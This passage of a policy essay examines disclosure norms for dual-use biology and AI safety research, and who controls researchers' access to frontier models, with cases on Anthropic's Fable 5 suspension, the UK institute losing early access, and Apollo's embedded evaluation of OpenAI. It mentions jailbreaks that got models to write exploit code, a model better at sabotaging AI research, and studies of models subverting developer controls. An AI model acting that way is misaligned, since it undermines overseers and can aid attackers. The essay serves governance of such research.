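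According to the National Academies, James Diggans, another co-author, said at a workshop that the experience had shown the need for "more formal norms around how we draw lines". He wanted a shared vocabulary so that people who disagree about an information hazard don't talk past each other. The team had needed weeks of discussion partly because it had no agreed scale.

### Biologists look for common rules

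Diggans was speaking at a meeting on 3–4 April 2025 about publishing biological research done on computers. The US National Science Foundation paid for the meeting, and 250 people attended. The meeting's record, the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), describes participants' individual views and contains no official recommendations.

Participants accepted that open publication lets other scientists check results and develop defences against disease. They also noted that a computer model does not usually cause physical harm by itself, because someone still needs knowledge, money and a laboratory to make a pathogen. But because release is permanent, many wanted scientists to assess risks long before submitting a paper. They wanted most work to remain open and only the riskiest to be restricted.

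Several participants favoured combining checks, such as editors' scrutiny, red teaming and selective access. Each check would be imperfect, but together they might make misuse too much trouble. This could stop an impatient amateur more easily than a well-funded group. Some also suggested "if-then" commitments, in which scientists agree in advance what they will restrict if a tool gains a particular ability. A majority wanted an authoritative working group to develop a framework for information hazards, starting with the most dangerous work.

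On 30 September 2025, the World Health Organization brought together representatives of major scientific journals and a preprint publisher to discuss publishers' role in governing dual-use research. The publishers already used authors' declarations, expert review and procedures for passing difficult papers to senior staff. But WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that their definitions of dual-use research differed from one another and that they found the risks increasingly complex to assess. They called for more consistent assessment, more expertise in new fields such as AI, and better management of sensitive data and code. Consistency matters because an author can send a paper rejected by a strict journal to a less strict one. The report acknowledges that authors can also avoid journals altogether.

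They usually do this by posting a *preprint*, a paper put online before peer review. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much dual-use material appears on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and narrowed them to 2,361 with a keyword search. They then used GPT-4.1, a language model, to read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent and score each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could make a pathogen spread more easily. In 232 papers, the average score on at least one criterion was 3 or higher.

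The model flagged 23% of the biology preprints it scored, but a keyword search had already selected those preprints for their sensitive subjects. If the same proportion held among the selected papers that the model didn't score, it would flag only about 1% of the whole collection. Random papers from outside the selection scored close to zero, so the model could at least distinguish sensitive subjects from ordinary ones.

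Even the lower figure is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues ran the scoring three times, and the runs agreed well enough to support exploratory conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria and firm conclusions on none. A second language model gave the selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flagged papers probably depends heavily on the model used. No large group of experts checked the results. The study also covers only titles and abstracts, which seldom contain enough detail to repeat an experiment. Its results could help an editor choose papers for closer reading, but they don't show how many of the papers could help someone cause harm.

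### Withholding makes safety claims hard to check

Some researchers think AI safety is already too secretive. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. Anyone can rerun a test of how well a program labels photos, but when a paper says that outside testers found no dangerous uplift from a model, readers may see neither the test nor the threshold for "dangerous". They cite Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies tested the model, but the company redacted important sections and outsiders couldn't repeat the main safety tests.

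Their proposal would require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, with the evidence for it and the exact system they tested. By default, authors would publish their prompts, code and scoring rules. If publishing these would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine them and publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If even the panel couldn't see the material, authors could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. The proposal's term for limiting a claim in this way is "right-scaling."

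The last rule is the best part of the proposal. It lets researchers keep a dangerous test secret, but they can't then expect readers to accept a strong conclusion based on that test. The rule would also discourage unnecessary secrecy, because researchers who withheld a test would have to weaken their own conclusions.

The panel would have five to seven members, all of them either staff of government AI institutes or academics without ties to AI companies. They would serve for three years and stay out of any case involving someone they had worked with in the previous five years. In a pilot, the panel would take at most five papers per conference cycle, very few for a conference that publishes thousands. Outside bodies such as METR would provide secure facilities for the review. METR depends on developers for access to their models, so it would be a poor choice to host the review of a paper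 by one of those companies.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer several objections. One is that dangerous tests must remain secret, to which they reply that confidential review already works for patients' data and unpatched software flaws. Another is that companies would stop submitting papers, to which they reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is informative.

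The second reply is less convincing. Companies often make their most important safety claims in *system cards*, the reports they publish on their own websites when they release a model, and a conference has no authority over those. The rule might therefore affect academics more than the companies whose secrecy prompted it. It would cover the intrusion study, whatever the result, because the study tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. Others could repeat the study only while the same model version was available.

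Safety research also goes unchecked for reasons other than secrecy. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie scored it alone, and a new paper usually can't cite a replication of itself because nobody has had time to do one. Still, replication is uncommon enough that publishing every prompt would not guarantee that anyone reran the test.

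### Between full release and secrecy

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share the sensitive parts with vetted outsiders, or announce the restriction now and release the material later. A committee would approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material and how, the likely harm, whether redaction would be enough, the level of disclosure, and when it would reconsider.

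A public log would record what kinds of material were withheld, who signed the decision and when it would be reconsidered. Anyone could appeal, and a new committee would then review the decision, with at least half its members having had no earlier involvement in the case. This would make it much harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding weak evidence.

However, the committee meets only when a researcher wants to withhold something. If the student posts her jailbreak generator in full, she avoids the paperwork, while a more careful colleague has to find two outsiders and fill in a form. Universities should therefore also require a short check before anyone releases a high-risk item.

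Wasil and colleagues proposed a pre-publication check for AI companies. Staff would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing research or sharing a model, and a Catastrophic Risk Review Board drawn from the company's safety and security teams would consider the risks. Several universities could share such a board. Wasil and colleagues also proposed that researchers store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date. A student could then prove that she made a discovery first without publishing it, which matters when her career depends on the credit.

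Trusted replicators could solve part of the reproducibility problem. The student would give her generator to another laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, and that laboratory would report whether it obtained similar success rates. Readers would learn whether the result was sound without receiving the tool. But the second laboratory would spend weeks on work that brings little credit, and it might need the same model version and permission to attack it. Funders could pay for the replication as part of the original grant.

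Delayed release is less burdensome, but it helps only if something useful happens during the delay. The student should tie the release of her prompts to a condition, such as the developers blocking them, and set a date to reconsider if they don't. For an altered open-weight model, she may never find a sensible condition, because nobody can repair the copies already in circulation.

Managed access can last longer, but someone has to decide who qualifies. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) offers guidance on rating a tool's risk, deciding who is a legitimate user and verifying applicants' identities. Its two principles are that access should depend on the tool's risk and that security must be balanced with fair access. The second is hard to apply because a well-known university can vouch for its staff more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country can.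 Applicants who are refused access should get reasons and a chance to appeal.

The restrictions could also cover too much. Jaime Yassif of NTI says it is unresolved whether controls on biological data should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the possibility that a system designed to stop misuse could delay scientists in an emergency. The same could happen in AI if defenders had to apply for details of an attack that criminals were already using. Organisations that manage access should therefore have a faster procedure for emergencies.

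None of these arrangements binds a researcher who posts the full paper on a preprint server. Sharma and colleagues suggest that servers let authors declare sensitive content with a tick-box, which would take almost no effort but depends on authors being honest. They also suggest that journals keep abstracts open and show detailed methods only to authenticated researchers, but this would achieve little if the preprint already included those methods.

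A preprint server could hold the few papers that raise serious concerns for a day or two while an expert reads them. Authors might object to the delay, and a determined author could still post the paper on a personal website. A funder has more influence because it can require a publication plan as a condition of the grant. The plan would list what the team will release, what it will withhold and who can approve changes, and it would cover preprints and code repositories as well as journals.

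## Who may study the most capable models

Researchers need access to a model before they have findings about it to publish or withhold. The developer usually decides who may use the most capable closed models, but in June 2026 the US government began to decide this too.

### The gates now in use

Most people use these models through a general release with filters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, anyone could subscribe, but the model passed some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful one and notified the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Subscribers can test the public product but can't easily find out what the model would do without its filters.

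Vetted programmes give selected organisations more access. Anthropic offered a small number of them Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, Anthropic extended access to its Mythos models to about 150 more organisations through Project Glasswing. Participants in such programmes can use abilities that the filters would block, but they are not necessarily allowed to publish how the model fails.

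Developers also give researchers free subscriptions or prepaid credits for using a model. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, announced in 2026, is meant to help people do science with the model. A chemist could use her account to analyse data or correct her code, but attempting a jailbreak would probably break her contract, because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to bypass safeguards. A company can therefore give away many accounts while refusing to let anyone test its safeguards, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much scrutiny it accepts. Free accounts do help with safety research that involves no attack, such as measuring how often a model gives wrong medical advice.

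Contracted testing usually lets outsiders examine a model before its public release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's reasons for inviting testers, which include checking its safety claims and guarding against blind spots. In February 2026 Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and found it better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research. Apollo Research also lists a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment of that model. Testers that can decline to give an assessment have some independence, but they still need the developer's invitation to test a model.

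The week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. The order divides testing among several security bodies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Days later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to reports relayed by the Center for AI Safety. Academics therefore lost a source of public test results as the government's access to models improved.

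### The Fable 5 episode

The first dispute over Fable 5 began within hours of its release and concerned research on AI itself. In one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would deliberately weaken Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Unlike the limits on cybersecurity and biology, this one would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that building it into the model's safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms.

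Researchers who normally disagree about openness all opposed Anthropic's policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

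Hidden weakening would also have distorted some safety research. A team measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would have recorded falsely low scores, and could easily have attributed them to the model's abilities rather than Anthropic's restriction. Even 0.03% of traffic could include most of the requests in such a study.

Anthropic had reversed the policy by the next day. It told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the limits visible. That solved the problem of misleading results, but the restriction on AI-development work remained, and the company warned that its filters might block more harmless requests as it adjusted them.

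The government intervened on 12 June. Anthropic announced that it had received an "export control directive" to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic said the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. To comply, it suspended both models for all customers, including American citizens. The Center for AI Safety said the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

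People who commented on the order disagreed about its purpose. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said that officials had used export controls but really wanted to block everyone. This is his inference, and the suspension could also have happened because a company that sells subscriptions online may not know its customers' nationalities.

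Accounts of what prompted the order also differ. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* says a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos reportedly alarmed the administration. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told the outlet that the jailbreak got Fable 5 to write *proofs of concept*, short programs that show a software flaw is exploitable. Both attackers and defenders can use these programs, and defenders need to understand a flaw before they repair it.

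Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she had seen a copy of the findings and that they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation of the model. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Both were campaigning against the order or criticising it publicly, but Anthropic later reported similar results from its own tests of weaker models. These accounts do not show what else the government knew, particularly about China.

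Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They argued that cutting off the models would slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. The best evidence for this comes from related models. Mozilla said its staff had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that they later fixed in one version of Firefox. This figure doesn't show how many flaws defenders would have found with Fable 5 and its filters, but it makes the signatories' concern reasonable.

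The government's position also had some merit. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself had considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release. If a jailbreak could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, the public version might pose much of the same danger. Anthropic answered that Fable 5 had better safeguards than any model before it, but these might still be inadequate for a more dangerous model.

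Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with the new classifier and proposed the severity scale for jailbreaks. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the classifier's false alarms partly support her prediction.

If the intrusion team had been using Fable 5 that week, the order would have excluded its foreign doctoral student and perhaps some of the volunteers. Anthropic's suspension would then have stopped everyone else. No ethics committee or careful experimental design could have prevented this. A team that depends on a closed frontier model should therefore choose a substitute before it recruits anyone and decide how it will handle a study that stops halfway.

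### The UK institute loses early access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it beforehand. The company had given similar American bodies access, and had never before excluded the institute from pre-release testing. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

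In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release. By his account, Anthropic was not singling out the institute. But the institute, a government body that had tested Anthropic's earlier models, now had no more access than any other foreign organisation.

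The same thing appeared to happen on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended this as the policy for every new frontier model from an American company. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication.

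However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. The official's claim is consistent with this only if the policy allows foreign partners to test a model after American testers have finished. The value of that access would then depend mainly on how much time remains before release. A foreign institute that gets a model two days before launch can't run demanding tests and report its findings in time for the developer to act.

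The institute could still test the released models, as universities can. But its findings may persuade a developer to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards if they arrive before the company starts selling it. American users lose too, because the institute's experts have found serious flaws in American models. The institute responded to the reports by stressing that the risks cross national borders. A policy of testing at home first is easy to defend if it sets a deadline for giving allies access. Without a deadline, it can keep out some of the most experienced testers.

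### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research explained at the end of that month why it wanted such access. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do damage inside the company before it goes on sale. That danger depends partly on the company's monitoring, which tests of a finished model cannot examine.

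Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. This is a good test of access as well as safety, because anyone can ask what evidence a particular claim requires.

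OpenAI and Apollo Research announced their agreement on 16 November. Six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months under what Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

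OpenAI made real concessions in the terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can query versions of models saved during training and see training results, including the models' available reasoning and the rewards they received. OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly what limited its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

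But OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also let the company ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion. If an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is useful, but readers would still not know what it was.

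Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, but by 4 December it was complaining publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot, perhaps so much that the evaluators could not determine whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

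OpenAI describes the access more favourably. It said the pilot would give Apollo access to models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. In November, it had told NPR that assessors had a process for getting official statements about things they had learned informally.

Both sides may be describing the same agreement accurately. In November OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and training versions for the first stage, so it could limit Apollo to part of one training run and argue that it had kept its promise. Apollo could still be right that such limited access would not support a conclusion about OpenAI's models in general. The EconoTimes report does not make clear whether OpenAI cut the scope after signing or interpreted it more narrowly than Apollo had expected. Apollo's final reports should settle much of this if they list the evidence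 it requested and the evidence it received.

The dispute does show that OpenAI fell short of what Altman had promised. The other assessors have narrow assignments too. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. Transluce, whose engagement lasts about six weeks, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Zvi observes that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access despite Altman's pledge. Another, Tomek Korbak, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Both know the arrangements well, though they may judge OpenAI harshly because it had just fired them.

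A university has less bargaining power than Apollo. If it joins a developer's programme, it should agree with the developer in writing on the claims it will test, the evidence it needs for each, and its right to report any failure to provide that evidence.

### Five questions to ask of any gate

A cybersecurity proposal offers a way to compare these three cases, which involve different models and decision-makers. In May 2026 Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, published a paper on "Responsible Advanced Access" by four employees of the American telecommunications company Comcast. They argue that individual developers should not decide privately who gets early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. They base their proposal on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Before that practice was adopted, researchers published flaws without warning and companies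 treated the researchers as criminals.

The paper addresses who is eligible, what participants must do, how access expands, who coordinates it and who defines the rules. The table covers these questions for each of the three cases.

| Question | Fable 5 directive | UK institute | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | US nationals under the order, but nobody after Anthropic's suspension | American testers first, according to Politico's sources | Apollo, as one of four organisations OpenAI accepted |
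| What must participants do? | Nationality decided access, whatever the user did | Work under existing arrangements with developers | Keep to an agreed scope, speak to approved staff and accept some redactions |
| How does access expand? | It stopped at once and returned later | Foreign partners wait for American tests to finish | Two stages are planned over four months |
| Who coordinates? | The US administration | A White House office, according to Politico's sources | OpenAI |
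| Who defines the rules? | The US administration | The same office, apparently by private request | OpenAI, after consulting the assessors |

Apollo's pilot does best on these questions, even though it led to a public quarrel. Apollo knew most of the terms before it started and could tell the public about them. In the other two cases, outsiders had to work out the rules from what companies and unnamed officials said. Nobody excluded by the Fable 5 order could have qualified by improving their security or explaining their research.

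The Comcast paper warns of three consequences when access depends on private decisions. Developers may leave whole industries unprotected because no company understands every system that society relies on. Selected firms gain an advantage over rivals, and rejected firms can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. Hurried, uncoordinated releases may also expose more flaws than defenders can handle. The paper proposes keeping sensitive technical details secret but publishing the criteria, the application process and the penalties for misuse, which it says would require no heavy regulation or new licences.

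The proposal also suits Comcast, because it would favour organisations whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and a large network operator is an obvious candidate. It names industry councils and a telecommunications advisory committee as possible coordinators, and some of its authors hold or have held positions in these bodies. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but a university may find it hard to qualify under criteria written for power companies and banks. For academic research, eligibility should depend on the research question, the team's ability to work safely and what the public would learn from the answer.

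### Researchers whom the gates leave out

Citizenship is a poor test of whether a researcher can be trusted. A hostile state can recruit an American citizen, and many foreign students in security laboratories have worked for years under people who know them. Governments may still have good reasons to exclude particular individuals or institutions. But a ban on all foreign nationals forces a university to drop either its foreign students from a project or the project itself, and it discourages lecturers from recruiting foreigners at all. Checking individuals, their institutions and the security of the computers they will use would be slower but much fairer.

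Exclusion also harms people other than those excluded. Swire compared the Fable 5 order to American rules of the early 1990s that treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. The Clinton administration later relaxed many of those controls. He told Scientific American that American banks depend on the security of foreign ones, so keeping good defensive tools from allies makes Americans less safe too. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that customers would turn from American companies to Chinese ones.

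Researchers outside rich countries may reach that point sooner. If a British government institute can lose its place, a university in a country without a close American alliance has little hope of getting an unreleased model. Vetting by reputation also favours institutions that the developer already knows. A laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka may have the best people to test whether safeguards work in local languages, but no contacts at the company and no money for thousands of queries. The African evaluation projects described earlier had similar difficulties. Developers could reserve places for such groups and let a regional university or public body vouch for them, if it had the money to check them.

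A developer that selects its own testers can leave out its most hostile critics without giving a reason, so a rejected applicant can seldom prove that her earlier criticism was the cause. The cases here contain no proven example of a developer refusing an academic for this reason, but they do show why people might worry. The employees OpenAI fired had worked closely on an outside investigation into one of the company's worst incidents. According to Zvi, the company's stated grounds concerned improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

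Governments can also penalise people for taking sides. Anthropic had brought in an experienced security researcher to help assess Amazon's findings, and Axios reports that the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". The researcher's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak works. A selection panel could reduce such bias by judging the research plan before seeing the applicants' names, although security checks would have to come later and could not be anonymous.

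Dependence on a developer's money is harder to avoid. A laboratory that runs its experiments on free credits may need the developer to renew them while it is writing an unfavourable paper. That could lead the researchers to soften their criticism even if nobody threatens them. Refusing all credits would protect their independence, but it would leave the research to rich universities. It would be better for developers to contribute to a common fund and for an independent panel to allocate credits for the whole length of each project. Researchers should also disclose the value of the credits they receive.

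Evaluation companies face a stronger version of this pressure because they may want a developer's business. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessment of the internal workings of OpenAI's models. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company with that much at stake in its relationship with a developer is a poor substitute for a university scientist who sells nothing to that developer.

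### Who should decide

Many developers would prefer to decide for themselves who studies their models, and their case is stronger than critics sometimes admit. Developers know what a model can do, can match access to a study's purpose, and can cut off a dangerous user within minutes. They also bear much of the blame if a tester steals the weights or causes an attack. An official reviewing applications would probably decide more slowly and know less about the system. OpenAI was not legally required to give evaluators access in November, though it had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and companies may offer less if every concession draws complaints.

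But a developer also decides what evidence about its own product the public will see. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly verify the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The hidden limits in Fable 5 raise a second doubt about leaving everything to developers, because a company may restrict research that would help its competitors and call the restriction a safety measure. The company may sincerely care about safety and also want to protect its position, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to a restriction.

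Governments have a better claim than companies to decide when a model threatens national security. They may have intelligence about foreign attackers that no company has, they can compel a developer to act, and voters can remove them. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in June 2026, has a financial interest in keeping its best model on the market. The Center for AI Safety reasonably argues that governments intervene when other technologies pose comparable dangers, so AI should not be exempt.

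The Fable 5 order showed how much damage this power can do without clear procedures. Woodward called it a "very blunt instrument". The government also has its own interests. The *Financial Times* reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks, and an agency that uses a model this way may not want outsiders to publish what the model can do. A government can legitimately restrict a dangerous model for a short time, but it should have to give reasons to a court or another independent body and review the order on a fixed date.

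Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* argues for a much more open approach. He thinks Anthropic should have created a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers the models without safeguards. In his view, science can't happen inside one company because it advances when many independent people examine an idea. He says he lost more trust in Anthropic because it secretly weakened its models than he would have if it had openly refused. He accepts that a developer may need to know who its users are.

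At present, researchers must persuade a developer to give them access. Under Lambert's proposal, access would be open by default and the developer would have to justify refusing it. Developers could no longer exclude a small university or an awkward critic by ignoring an email. The policy would also produce more replications, because a second team could get the same access as the first.

Lambert goes too far when he says there is no reason to deny academics access. An honest lecturer may still have a weak password, or a student who copies a dangerous answer to an unprotected laptop. University laboratories vary widely in security, and attackers would soon learn which ones held accounts without safeguards. Academics should therefore get, by default, the lowest level of access that can answer their research question. Someone measuring refusals needs a stable version of the public product and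 permission to test it, and there are few good reasons to deny her either. A researcher who wants an unfiltered model to build working attacks should first have to show that she can contain it.

Public rules could combine these approaches by binding whoever controls access to the models. They would let developers choose among applicants and let governments block access in an emergency, but both would have to publish criteria, answer within a deadline and allow appeals. Aspen Digital's five questions would be a good starting point for such rules, with academics added to the eligible groups. Some applications would still fail, but researchers would know why and could fix faults in their security or study design.

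Rules can also be too vague to help. The European Union's code of practice, for example, refers to "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues found that it does not define the term. A draft American bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan includes mandatory independent audits of frontier developers, but that requirement would not by itself give university researchers access. Useful rules would state how many days a tester gets, which version of the model she receives and what happens if the developer refuses. They would take time to write, and officials would have to revise them as models changed.

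The hardest part is making a government follow rules that it can set aside in the name of national security. Published criteria would not have stopped the Fable 5 order if the law had let officials ignore them. Legislators could at least require officials to specify in any suspension order whether it covers research and who can grant exceptions. If a suspended model is safe to run in isolation, vetted teams could finish their studies on the developer's computers while public access remains suspended. The intrusion team might lose a week of work rather than its volunteers, and the government would get independent evidence about whether the danger that prompted the order was real.

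## How multistakeholder groups have tried to set the rules

Anyone able to write rules for research on frontier models is likely to have a conflict of interest. A developer would be regulating its own critics, and a government may want to use the models it restricts. A *multistakeholder group* tries to avoid this by having companies, officials, academics and campaigners work on the guidance together. Five efforts of roughly this kind affect this research: the Partnership on AI's work on publication, the Frontier Model Forum, RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, the drafting of the EU's code of practice, and the Asilomar process on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, which began in April 2026.

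### How a group turns disagreement into guidance

The convener of a group chooses its question, which can settle a good deal before discussion begins. The RUSI taskforce asked how to make outside access secure, whereas a campaign group might have asked why developers are allowed to refuse it. Hurel and colleagues also limited the taskforce to closed models and to testing by evaluation companies or independent researchers, so it didn't consider open-weight models or what regulators should be able to demand.

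These efforts also need funding. Google supported RUSI's project. George C. Lee II, a Middlebury graduate, paid for the Asilomar conference, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The center, which is part of Middlebury, convened the conference.

Organisers then decide whom to invite and in what capacity. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) bases its advice to them partly on research into *track II diplomacy*, in which well-connected people discuss a dispute without officially representing their governments. People who speak only for themselves can be franker. A company's safety researcher might admit in such a meeting that the company's tests are poor, but this would not commit the company to improving them.

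A few people write the text after consulting a larger group. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on the risks of outside evaluation, how they vary with the type of access, and how to reduce them. Between workshops, Hurel and colleagues asked for comments on drafts of the Access–Risk Matrix. Participants and other specialists reviewed the whole paper in January and February 2026. In all, 39 experts contributed, and three authors decided how to respond to their comments.

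The Frontier Model Forum relies more on its members, all of them developers. In an early account of its work, the Forum describes internal groups of experts on biology and cybersecurity, as well as workshops and interviews with outsiders. It publishes the results under its own name. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), for example, incorporates lessons from companies that adopted safety frameworks early. Members should find such guidance easy to follow, because much of it describes what some of them already do.

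The people and organisations named in a multistakeholder document do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, warn that with so many authors, "authorship does not imply agreement with every point". NTI (2025) invited people to sign a statement on AI and biology, but listed their employers for identification only. The Asilomar principles cite discussions among more than 100 experts, but the conference's secretariat adopted them. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, do not mention any approval by the other participants, so it would be wrong to describe the principles as endorsed by 100 experts.

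Finally, guidance only works if somebody follows it. A company may do so because the guidance is useful, because customers expect it, or because the law gives it a reason to. Only the EU code offers a legal reason, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

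| Effort | Convener | Funding | Share of academics | Output | Legal force | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication norms | Partnership on AI | Companies and foundations | Universities are among its members; share unknown | Six recommendations, 2021 | None | Hard to trace, since NeurIPS had already required impact statements in 2020 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Its member companies | None among members; some consulted | Briefs, technical reports and an information-sharing agreement | No public legal force | Members signed the agreement |
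| RUSI taskforce | RUSI | Google | Unknown; at least three of the 27 people it thanks by name | Access–Risk Matrix and security controls, 2026 | None | Not found in its report or the account of its follow-up event |
| EU code | European Commission's AI Office | Public money | Academics among the chairs; overall share unknown | Code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the AI Act | 21 signatories to the whole code in September 2026 |
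| Asilomar process | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | George C. Lee II | 25 of the 42 people on the programme | Seven principles, 2026 | None | Not found in the organisers' announcements |

A company's signature is weak evidence of adoption, because it doesn't show whether the company has changed what it does. But RUSI's taskforce took up the Frontier Model Forum's account of why developers need outside assessments, so guidance can spread between groups even if no company announces adopting it.

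### Whether companies set the agenda

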